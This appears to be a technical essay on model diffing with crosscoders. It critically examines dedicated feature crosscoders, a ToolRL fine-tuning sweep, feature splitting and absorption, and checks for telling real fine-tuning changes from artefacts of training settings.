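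The comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model gives stronger support for the screen. Earlier research led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences between American and Chinese models, but not the feature they found for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Suppressing this feature makes GPT-OSS-20B attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to give, although it mostly invents them. Amplifying it makes the model refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. The number of reserved slots can't explain such a specific effect on behaviour.

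A screen also has to catch most of the relevant features, and the case for the DFC is weaker here. The three runs at 5% found ten kinds of politically relevant feature between them. Only CCP alignment appeared in all three, and five of the ten appeared in just one. On average, a run found 5.3 of the ten, and all three may have missed others. The DFC may still catch more than an ordinary crosscoder, but a single run can miss many relevant features.

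Pooling the feature lists from several seeds would help. Each seed requires training a separate crosscoder, which takes about 24 hours on a single GPU once the activations are available. Describing and checking the features may be the greater obstacle, since it took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment.

The step that shortens the list can also lose features. In this step, Claude flagged features using instructions that listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and several other known harms, followed by a general category for anything else concerning. Anthropic presents model diffing as a way to find "unknown unknowns", the risks that human-written tests miss because no one has thought of them. A harmful behaviour that looked innocuous in a one-line description could get its own slot in the DFC and still not reach a human reader.

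The other part of the defence is that Jiralerspong and Bricken call only the representation exclusive, not the concept behind it. Llama can have a concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party even though the feature sits in Qwen's block. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for this concept, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations, and that this shows up as a difference in behaviour.

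This answers the objection that both models must have the concept of hiking trails, since they could divide it up differently, so that no single direction in one matches a single direction in the other. But it also makes exclusivity a much weaker finding, because two separately trained models could differ in thousands of such ways without behaving differently in any way a reviewer would care about. A feature's presence in a reserved slot isn't evidence even for this narrower claim, because the mask would keep any feature there out of the other model's reconstruction. The evidence has to come from the exclusivity score, with the weaknesses described above, and from the steering experiments.

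### From two different models to a fine-tune

A fine-tuned model and its base probably differ in far fewer concepts than Llama and Qwen do, so an exclusive share that suits two unrelated models could be much too large for them. In the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma's base and chat models, 301 of the 73,728 features passed the strict version of Latent Scaling. A DFC of the same size with an exclusive share of 5% would reserve 3,686 slots for the chat model, about twelve times as many. A DFC might find features that an ordinary crosscoder misses, but it would have to find thousands of them to fill the block.

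In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with such pairs, or "mirror features", where the exclusive features of one model resemble those of the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen this in crosscoders without reserved blocks. They found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features on the two sides, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behaviour. The symmetry in numbers that puzzled them is built into a DFC whenever the researcher gives both models the same share of slots. The researcher can then judge only from the features' meanings whether fine-tuning added something or the crosscoder stored one concept twice.

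Kassem and colleagues, who include Jiralerspong, go further and write that DFCs do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning in practice. However, their comparison on ten narrowly fine-tuned models covers ordinary crosscoders and tied features, but not DFCs. Shportko and colleagues did train DFCs on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

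## What did a sweep of 48 crosscoders on one fine-tuned model show?

Shportko and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to call external tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on this one pair of models and measured how each affected tool use. Thirty-six were DFCs, covering every combination of two dictionary sizes (8,192 and 16,384), three values of k (45, 90 and 160) and three exclusive shares (3%, 5% and 10%), each with and without a penalty on exclusive features. The other 12 were standard crosscoders with no reserved blocks, at the same sizes and values of k, with and without an L1 penalty.

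The DFCs reserve between about 245 and 1,638 slots per model. The sweep can show whether the settings also affect what these slots contain and how much of the trained behaviour the crosscoder captures.

### The two models and the training text

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained the fine-tuned model in *ToolRL*, using RL on 4,000 examples with rewards for following a set format and making the right tool calls. They started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which already follow instructions, but Shportko and colleagues used the plain Qwen2.5-3B as the base model in their comparison. The comparison therefore probably covers instruction training as well as RL, and a feature exclusive to the tuned model could come from either.

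The crosscoders also had little training data. The model card for one of the 48, antebe1's *cc-D8k-nol1-k45*, lists about 40,000 web texts and 40,000 tool-use samples, with only the last token of each used. The tool-use samples include repeats to reach that number. If they are the 4,000 examples from the RL training, the crosscoder had about 44,000 distinct pairs of activations to learn at least 8,192 features from. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs.

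### What the tool-use score measures

In the main test, the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations at layer 13, and the model then answers 100 held-out prompts. A response counts as correct if the tool it names roughly matches one listed in the prompt, even if another tool would be better. A sensible reply without a tool call counts as a failure, even though Qian and colleagues included examples in which the model should reply directly. They also count it as a success when their model asks which film the user wants to see instead of calling a tool that buys tickets.

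The unmodified RL model scored 19%. With the reconstruction in place, the average score rose by 31.1 percentage points to 50.1%, and all 48 crosscoders produced some gain. This is odd because a reconstruction normally loses information. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features removes noise. Another possible explanation is that half of the training text was tool use, so an imperfect reconstruction may shift any activation towards those typical of tool use. Training a crosscoder only on web text would help distinguish between the two explanations.

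Better reconstruction was not associated with larger gains either. The correlation between reconstruction error and gain was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.36).

### How much each setting mattered

The full table of results makes it possible to average the gain for each setting:

| Setting | Runs | Mean gain (points) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved block | 12 | 32.9 | 16 and 51 |
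| Exclusive share 3% | 12 | 27.5 | 18 and 37 |
| Exclusive share 5% | 12 | 30.3 | 7 and 45 |
| Exclusive share 10% | 12 | 33.6 | 14 and 64 |
| D = 8,192 | 24 | 32.5 | 7 and 64 |
| D = 16,384 | 24 | 29.7 | 14 and 48 |
| k = 45 | 16 | 31.1 | 14 and 51 |
| k = 90 | 16 | 29.3 | 16 and 45 |
| k = 160 | 16 | 32.9 | 7 and 64 |

Among the DFCs, the mean gain rises with the exclusive share, by 6 points from 3% to 10%. The standard deviation across all 48 runs is 9.7 points. Among 12 pairs of runs with the same size, k and penalty, the 10% version beats the 3% version in nine, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. The steady rise also depends on two runs. Without the run at +64, the mean for 10% falls to 30.8, and without the run at +7, the mean for 5% rises to 32.5, so 5% does best without both runs.

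Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that reserving slots helps, because the standard crosscoders reserve none and did about as well as the DFCs that reserve the most. A researcher who looked only at the DFCs might miss this and conclude that larger exclusive blocks capture more of what RL taught the model.

Doubling the dictionary lowered the mean gain by less than 3 points. The effect of k is also unclear, since the middle value did worst. Judging by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on SAEs, a k of 45 would be far too low for a model of this size. If low k did blend concepts here, this did not noticeably reduce the tool-use score.

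Some of the spread comes from testing on only 100 prompts, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 5 points, about as large as most of the differences between settings. The rest could come from the settings or from chance in training, and the sweep can't separate these two causes because it contains only one run of each combination. Training 16 combinations with three random seeds each would also have taken 48 runs, and would have shown how much runs with the same settings differ.

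One row of the table is also inconsistent. For the DFC with 16,384 features, k = 90, a 10% share and the penalty on, the table gives a score of 52% and a gain of 27 points, but 52 − 19 is 33. The row's other scores for the RL model match those in the row above, so the scores may have been copied by mistake and the gain may be right. Shportko and colleagues use 27 in their averages. Using 33 would raise the mean for the 10% share from 33.6 to 34.1, which changes none of the comparisons.

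### 819 slots and seven usable features

A DFC with 8,192 features and an exclusive share of 10% has 819 slots for the RL model. To find the ones related to tool use, Shportko and colleagues looked for features that fired on at least 30% of tool-use text and at most 10% of general text, then ranked them by how strongly their activations separated the two kinds of text. In the DFC they used for steering, which had k = 45 and the penalty on, only seven exclusive features met both thresholds, fewer than 1% of the 819 slots.

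They steered with one or more of these features by adding to the RL model's activations

Σ (α − 1) zⱼ dⱼ(tuned)

where α is the steering strength. At α = 32, each chosen feature adds 31 extra copies of its current contribution. They tested each combination of features and strength on 40 prompts, and reported the best strength for each number of features:

| Features steered | DFC, exclusive | DFC, shared | Standard crosscoder |
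|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65.0 | +32.5 | +47.5 |
| 2 | +65.0 | +17.5 | +57.5 |
| 5 | +47.5 | +47.5 | +57.5 |
| 7 | +47.5 | +27.5 | not tested |
| 33 | – | not tested | +70.0 |
| 38 | – | +62.5 | not tested |

The paper's text describes one feature as matching the effect of all seven, but its detailed results show that steering all seven was worse, at +47.5 points. The standard crosscoder reached a slightly higher peak of +70, using 33 features. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the two designs are about equally effective, and that the main advantage of a DFC is that it concentrates control in one feature.

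This advantage may be smaller than the comparison of one against 33 makes it seem. With 40 prompts, each prompt counts for 2.5 points, so the standard crosscoder with two features came within three prompts of the DFC's best result. Across 30 combinations of strength and number of features shared by both designs, the average difference was less than a tenth of a point.

How many features a researcher needs to steer also depends on the settings. A second DFC of the same size and exclusive share, but with k = 160 and no penalty on exclusive features, worked best when many features were steered at moderate strength. The finding that one feature controls tool use is therefore a result about one dictionary, and may not describe how RL changed the model. The single-feature result did hold at seven of the nine layers tested, where one exclusive feature gave at least +35 points. At the other two,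 layers 18 and 24, the exclusive block contained no usable tool feature.

The baseline for these gains is also unclear. In the sweep, reconstruction with this DFC brought the RL model to 57% without steering. Adding 65 points would exceed 100%, so the baseline for steering must be lower unless the 40 prompts were much harder. It may be the unmodified model's 19%. But in the only example printed in the paper, the model runs on the reconstruction both before and after steering. If the other steered runs also used the reconstruction and the baseline did not, reconstruction could account for up to 38 of the 65 points.

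That example also shows how steering can raise the score without improving the answer. The prompt lists seven tools for handling lists and text. Before steering, the model replies that the request is unclear and asks for details. After steering, it makes up a user request to split a list of five numbers into chunks of two, then calls a tool to do it. The second response counts as correct. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how inclined the model is to make tool calls and did not test how well the base model could use tools with better prompting.

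Steering shows that amplifying a feature can cause tool calls, but not that the RL model normally relies on that feature. Removing the feature would test this. Fujisawa and Kondo ran such a test in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, using a Qwen3-4B model trained by RL on mathematics. The features specific to the trained model reappeared across random seeds, but removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random control of matched size. As a control, which they present as a check on their code, Shportko and colleagues steered the RL model with features exclusive to the base model. This had no effect, and could not have had one, because the mask sets those features' decoders for the RL model to zero. Steering with random directions of equal size would be a better control.

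### Does the partition find a difference or create one?

Shportko and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features form a distinct group. They applied UMAP to the decoder directions of a DFC with 819 exclusive slots per model. UMAP turns long vectors into points on a flat map while trying to keep similar vectors close together. The two exclusive blocks and the shared block appeared as three separate regions. For comparison, they took a standard crosscoder of the same size and k, and labelled the 819 features that leaned most towards each model as exclusive.

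| | DFC | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour purity, RL model's features | 0.984 | 0.158 |
| Agreement between clusters on the map and the labels | 0.93 | 0.08 |

Purity is the fraction of a feature's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the feature. Chance purity would be about 0.10, because 819 features are a tenth of the dictionary. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition itself produces the separation and changes the directions of features as well as their lengths.

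The comparison supports the first part of that conclusion, but it also makes the map weaker evidence about RL. Both crosscoders compared the same two models, so if the separation appears only with the partition, the models alone don't explain it. The partition might help training isolate a real difference that the standard crosscoder blurs, or it might equally well divide any two models, even identical ones, into three neat groups.

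Part of the separation may follow from the mask. Suppose UMAP compares features by their two decoder vectors joined end to end. A feature exclusive to the RL model then has the form (d, 0), and one exclusive to the base model has the form (0, d). Their cosine similarity is 0, even if both represent the same concept with the same direction d. A shared feature (d, d) has a similarity of 0.71 with either. UMAP would then place these three features in different regions of the map, even though they represent the same concept.

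An untrained DFC would show how much of the purity comes from the mask alone, and a DFC trained on two copies of the base model would show how much training adds to the purity when the models don't differ. Kassem and colleagues ran the second kind of check on Delta-Crosscoder.

The meanings of the features are better evidence of a real difference. In the DFC on the map, the ten exclusive features that best separated tool-use text from general text had descriptions such as "instructions for tool calls" and "requests requiring external tools". The top feature separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. But only four of the ten descriptions reached 80% accuracy, the threshold for counting a feature as interpretable, and three scored 55% or lower, against 50% for guessing. The tool-use prompts also share a fixed template, so a feature that recognises the template would separate them from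 web text without representing anything about choosing tools. Shportko and colleagues describe the exclusive features as detectors of this kind of structure.

### Filter or sink?

Shportko and colleagues argue that the exclusive block is only a filter, which concentrates the most model-specific part of the change from RL while the rest stays in shared features. If the block worked as intended, it would be what they call a sink, holding everything that RL added. The steering results support the filter interpretation, since the shared block contained more features related to tool use than the exclusive block did, and steering 38 of them had almost as much effect as steering the best exclusive feature.

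A second argument comes from what the researchers call capability spillover. When they replaced the base model's activations with a reconstruction, its score rose from 0% to an average of 6.8% without further training. Before this change, the base model named suitable tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. The mask keeps the RL model's exclusive features out of the base model's reconstruction, so the DFCs could produce this effect only through other parts of the dictionary.

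This may be a weaker sign of a shared capability than it seems. According to the model card, the encoder sums contributions from both models. If the RL model's activations also went into the encoder during this test, the base model's reconstruction would include information directly from the RL model. The spillover scores also look suspicious because the three standard crosscoders with an L1 penalty have exactly the same base-model scores at both dictionary sizes (12%, 3% and 4%).

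The third argument uses the penalty on exclusive features. Shportko and colleagues found that it reduced the RL model's gain from 34.8 to 25.8 points at a 5% share and from 35.2 to 32.0 at 10%. They infer that it pushes information about tools into the shared block, where it is less useful to the RL model and more likely to spill over. Averaging the rest of the table allows a check on the second half of this explanation:

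| Exclusive share | RL model's gain, penalty off | Penalty on | Spillover, penalty off | Penalty on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28.2 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 34.8 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 35.2 | 32.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

At a 5% share, where the gain fell most, spillover barely changed. At 10%, spillover rose by 3 points, but the fall in the gain depends on one pair of runs. Without the run at +64 and its penalised counterpart, the gain instead rises from 29.4 points without the penalty to 33.4 with it. The fall at 5% is more robust. The run at +7 accounts for much of it, but without that pair the gain still falls from 35.4 to 29.6 points. Across all 18 pairs, the penalty lowered the gain in 11 and raised it in seven.

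The penalty may not test the exclusive block cleanly in any case. As the paper prints the loss, the sparsity terms are

λ(shared) × mean z over shared features
+ ½ λ(exclusive) × ( mean z over RL-only and shared features + mean z over base-only and shared features )

Shared features appear in both parts of the last bracket, so the "exclusive" penalty, when switched on, is about twice as large for a shared feature as for an exclusive one.

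The penalty also looks very weak. If 45 features are active, each with strength 10, the average strength across all 8,192 features is 0.055, and multiplying by a λ of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.000055. The average reconstruction error was 0.031, more than 500 times as large. If the code follows the printed formula, the runs with and without the penalty may be near-repeats of each other. Their gains differ by as much as 39 points, which would mean that chance in training can produce a larger difference than any average difference between settings in the sweep.

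## When is a new feature only an old one that was split, absorbed or reused?

One dictionary may represent a concept with a single broad feature, while another may use several narrow ones. If a diff lists one of those narrow features as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, the feature can look like a new concept even though the base model already had the concept. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from SAEs trained on a single model, and it applies only partly to crosscoders.

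### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes it in dictionaries of several sizes trained on a one-layer language model. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three such features, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Of the three, one tended to fire on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes to readable text. Features could also merge as the dictionary grew, so the splits did not form a simple tree.

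Absorption happens when a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one, so the general feature doesn't fire on them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the main "starts with S" feature fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" feature disrupted the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had little effect.

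The sparsity rule causes absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent both the word and its first letter with one feature, using one activation instead of two without losing accuracy. In a toy model with four concepts, the SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the general concept into the specific one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

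Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features for two correlated concepts blends them. In the simplest case, the SAE had one feature for two concepts, and the second concept occurred only on a fifth of the tokens that contained the first. The feature mainly tracked the first concept, but it was also about a quarter as similar to the second as to the first. The SAE blends concepts because this lowers reconstruction error, which is also the cause when the quota k is too low. With a low quota, though, the dictionary can have a feature for each concept and still leave some out on individual tokens.

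Researchers measured hedging in real models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and continuing training. An old feature that had contained part of a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. For example, one new feature fired on links to CSS, the code that sets a web page's style. The old feature that lost the most was for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for such links. Hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536.

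A researcher therefore can't avoid both problems by choosing the right size. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to avoid this choice by nesting smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on. A general feature among the first 2,048 can't leave gaps for later features to fill, because the smallest dictionary has to work without them. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and each first letter needed one feature instead of three. The variance explained fell only from 72% to 70%.

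But the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder are small, so they mix correlated features together, a problem called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that giving these dictionaries less weight in the loss improved several measures of feature quality, though it did not fully eliminate hedging or absorption.

### Does a larger dictionary find anything new?

Some features in a larger SAE represent something that a smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces a test for identifying them, called stitching, which adds a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. A fall in error means the feature adds information, while a rise means the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

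Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the experiments on GPT-2, a small and much-studied OpenAI model, use a shortcut. A feature counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were missing from an SAE half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

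Many of the other features were finer versions or combinations of features in the smaller SAE. To separate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts resembled features from smaller SAEs, though together they explained only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's directions. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

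In model diffing, an unfamiliar exclusive feature could therefore be a combination of concepts the base model already had. Kassem and colleagues found that crosscoder features split when they enlarged the dictionary of their Delta-Crosscoder. The experiments on absorption and hedging used SAEs, but crosscoders should have both problems too because they have the same kind of reconstruction error and sparsity rule. The SAE results can't be used to estimate how many false exclusive features to expect.

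### One refusal feature or three

In an invented example, a base model and its fine-tuned version represent refusal with the same direction. The text contains equal numbers of requests about weapons, drugs and hacking, and the fine-tuned model refuses all of them. A small crosscoder has one refusal feature, which has activation 1 whenever the fine-tuned model refuses. A larger crosscoder has a separate refusal feature for each topic. The scores use the formula of Minder and colleagues, where 0.5 means shared and a score above 0.9 counts as exclusive.

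| What the base model refuses | Score of the single feature | Scores for weapons, drugs, hacking | Exclusive features, small and large dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three topics | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 and 0 |
| Weapons and drugs | 0.67 | 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 | 0 and 1 |
| None of them | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1 and 3 |

If the base model already refuses everything, splitting creates no features exclusive to one model, because all three pieces write equally to both. A reader would be misled only if they compared the two dictionaries and assumed that any feature missing from the smaller one was new to the model.

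If the base model refuses only weapons and drugs, the single feature's best base decoder has length 2/3, and the feature scores too low to count as exclusive. The larger dictionary reveals a real change that the smaller one hid by averaging. But the hacking feature points in the same direction as the other two refusal features, so fine-tuning has extended an old concept to a new topic. If the base model refuses none of the requests, the larger dictionary counts one change three times.

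Absorption could also make an old concept look lost. Suppose both models refuse the same requests, and fine-tuning adds the habit of suggesting a helpline whenever the model refuses. Refusal and the helpline have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The three dictionaries below all reconstruct both models perfectly:

| Features | L1 cost per refusal | Places in the BatchTopK quota |
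|---|---|---|
| Shared refusal, plus a helpline feature for the fine-tuned model | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Refusal for the base model, plus refusal with helpline for the fine-tuned model | 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 | 2 |
| One feature: refusal in the base model, refusal with helpline in the fine-tuned model | 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 | 1 |

The first dictionary is the most accurate description, but both sparsity rules favour an alternative. Under the L1 penalty, training could produce separate features for the two models. The diff would then show that fine-tuning had removed refusal and introduced something else, although it had removed nothing. BatchTopK favours the single combined feature. This avoids showing a false loss, but the helpline is then missing from the list of exclusive features, as the apology was in the earlier example. More slots would not help, because the first dictionary needs only two.

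Latent Scaling would show that the refusal direction had not been lost, since it would fit the fine-tuned model's activations as well as the base model's. No one appears to have measured how often real crosscoders produce this error.

### Features that change with the random seed

Even two dictionaries of the same size can divide up a model's concepts differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in a Llama 3 8B run had a close match in the other run, compared with 42% of the 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so even a feature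 with a clear meaning may not appear in another run.

Capacity settings also affect how much the features from different runs overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and higher values of k, and more with an L1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the same effects on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

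| Sparsity rule | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK, k = 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK, k = 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| L1 penalty, L0 of 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared only decoder directions, report higher figures than Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and required features to match in both the encoder and the decoder. More training made features more stable at first, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

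A reproducible feature can still be misleading. The L1 penalty gave the most stable features here, but in Minder and colleagues' work it also gave the most features wrongly identified as exclusive. A bias in the loss can produce the same mistake in every run, whatever the seed. Raising k may reduce blending, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, but it also makes the features less reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee consistency either.

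Stability is still useful for ruling features out. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features received descriptions that scored well in automated tests, but few of those features reappeared with another seed.

Removing the trained model's unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable features. But the unstable features were not just noise, because together their directions covered roughly the same part of the activation space in every run. The team reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while the features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and the seed determines which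 set the SAE learns. Likewise, two crosscoders might have different exclusive features that together identify the same part of the activation space as changed, and comparing the features one at a time would miss this.

### Are the finer China features discoveries?

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the narrow Qwen features in their larger reserved blocks as evidence that a DFC finds more meaningful differences than an ordinary crosscoder. But a narrow feature such as the Taiwan one could be new, or it could be split from the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

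The Taiwan feature could also have moved from the shared block. All the DFCs had the same total number of features, so a larger exclusive block meant a smaller shared one. The DFC with 1% blocks had about 128,000 shared features. One of those might already represent Taiwan, but a search limited to that DFC's Qwen block would not find it.

Stitching could decide between these possibilities. A researcher would add the Taiwan feature to the 1% DFC and measure the error in Qwen's reconstruction on text about Taiwan:

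- If the error falls, the smaller block's dictionary lacked this information, and the feature is a discovery relative to that dictionary.
- If the error rises, the dictionary already had it. Removing the broad Party feature and then any shared Taiwan feature, one at a time, would show which of them the new feature duplicates.

The test should use several seeds of the 1% DFC, because the feature could be missing from one run by chance. Cosine similarity would be a quicker check, but its threshold would need calibrating for Qwen, since Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A clear fall in error would show only that one dictionary had missed something in Qwen. Stitching doesn't test whether Llama represents Taiwan in the same way.

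### Old concepts in new contexts

A concept can also look new because fine-tuning changed when the model uses it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the mirrored groups of exclusive features they kept finding. For instance, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also carry information from the user's prompt, or occur more often with a related feature. The two versions would then be active on partly different tokens.

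Their second toy model supports this, since the same mirroring appeared when concepts were rarely active in both models at once. In real models, the two groups stayed symmetric even after the team reserved some features for what the models share, so competition for slots doesn't seem to cause the symmetry.

The tied crosscoder is a design that lets one concept be active at different times in the two models. Each feature becomes a group with one direction per model, as usual, but three activations: one for both models, one for the base model alone and one for the fine-tuned model alone. The reconstructions, leaving out the constant terms, are

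ĥ(base) = Σⱼ ( zⱼ(shared) + zⱼ(base) ) dⱼ(base)

ĥ(tuned) = Σⱼ ( zⱼ(shared) + zⱼ(tuned) ) dⱼ(tuned)

A concept that the two models use on partly different tokens takes up two or three features in an ordinary crosscoder, but only one group here. An extra weight in the penalty, set to 2, encourages the crosscoder to use the shared activation whenever both models use the concept. The measure of a concept's novelty is then how often the fine-tuned model uses it alone, relative to how often both models use it.

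Its developer first showed that changing how two concepts go together can produce mirrored features in an ordinary crosscoder. He fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on text that ended in "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct colours, and the other learned to swap them half the time. A crosscoder comparing the copies had one feature exclusive to each. Both features promoted both colours, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. But when he compared the colour-swapping copy with the original model, only the colour-swapping copy had such a feature. The feature most similar to it was a shared one, with a similarity of 0.91. The cut-offs for exclusive features were also loose, at 0.3 and 0.7.

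A tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups, trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, linked several chat behaviours to older ones. In one group, the chat model's activation fired when the assistant refused a user, and the base model's fired on refusals in ordinary web text. In another refusal group, the base model's activation fired on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training may therefore have built the assistant's refusals partly from several older forms of refusal.

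Every group that fired for the chat model alone fired more often for both models together, so the crosscoder found no entirely new concept. That result could depend on the extra weight in the penalty, because a higher weight makes the crosscoder more likely to combine different concepts in one group, and 2 was the only value tested. The evidence that the combined activations belong to one concept comes mainly from reading the texts where they are strongest.

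### When a split is still useful

A feature can be useful even if it is only a piece of an older one. The digit feature that split off from the base64 feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* predicted a non-digit next, because the tokenizer normally joins two digits in a row into one token. The model had learned this regularity, but the broad feature did not show it. A broad feature for "the" in mathematical writing predicted words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning text predicted "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues argue that such splits reflect real differences in what the model predicts.

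The same reasoning applies to a diff. In the refusal example, an auditor could learn which requests the fine-tuned model has begun to refuse only from the larger dictionary's hacking feature. For Qwen, a researcher could amplify the Taiwan feature and the broad Party feature separately and compare the effects. If the Taiwan feature changed answers about Taiwan but not about Hong Kong, while the broad feature changed both, the narrower one would be worth having even if stitching showed that it was a split.

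Absorption limits this defence, because a narrow feature can be useful while making the general one less reliable. An auditor who monitored only a general refusal feature could miss all refusals of hacking requests if a hacking-specific feature had absorbed them. The general feature's description and strongest examples would still look right, so the auditor would have to test it on hacking requests to notice the gap.

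## How can a real change be told from one the settings produced?

A list of exclusive features from one crosscoder doesn't reveal which entries come from fine-tuning and which from the settings. Besides Latent Scaling, which tests whether the base model's activations already contain a feature's direction, researchers have four main checks:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
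| Repeating the diff with other seeds and settings | Features that appeared by chance, or at one setting only | Mistakes that every run makes |
| A null comparison, where nothing of interest has changed | Results the tool would give anyway | Which individual features are real |
| A planted change | A tool that misses changes of that kind | Whether it finds natural changes, which may be weaker |
| Causal tests | Features with no effect on behaviour | Whether fine-tuning created the feature |

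### Repeating the diff

The simplest check is to train again with another random seed, but a few runs give only limited evidence. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five DFCs that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen. A feature that appears in only 55% of runs would still appear in all five about one time in 20. Absence is even weaker evidence, since a feature that appears in half of all runs will be missing from three in a row one time in eight.

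Repeat runs need to vary the seed and the settings separately. For example, training with three seeds at each of two dictionary sizes would show whether results differ more between sizes than between seeds. Repeat runs can't reveal a bias in the training objective, though. An L1 crosscoder would presumably mislabel some features as exclusive to one model with any seed, and Minder and colleagues found these errors only by going back to the activations and changing the sparsity rule.

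### Comparing a model with itself

A diff tool returns nothing when a programmer compares a file with itself. The equivalent test for a crosscoder is to train it on two copies of the same model.

When Kassem and colleagues ran this test on Delta-Crosscoder, the relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed their causal checks. A null range like this can replace an arbitrary cut-off. When they trained Delta-Crosscoder on fine-tuned models without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature scored only 0.525 (printed as 52.5), which they call comparable to their usual results. That is about 0.55 on Minder and colleagues' scale, well within the range for shared features, so a conventional cut-off would discard the feature even though it lies outside the null range. A fair comparison would need a null range for the same model and settings.

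The test was also easier than it looks. Between identical copies, the difference in activations is zero on every token, so Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss term becomes

‖ Σ zⱼ ( dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base) ) ‖²

which is smallest when each feature's two decoder vectors are equal. The objective itself therefore pushes the scores towards 0.5.

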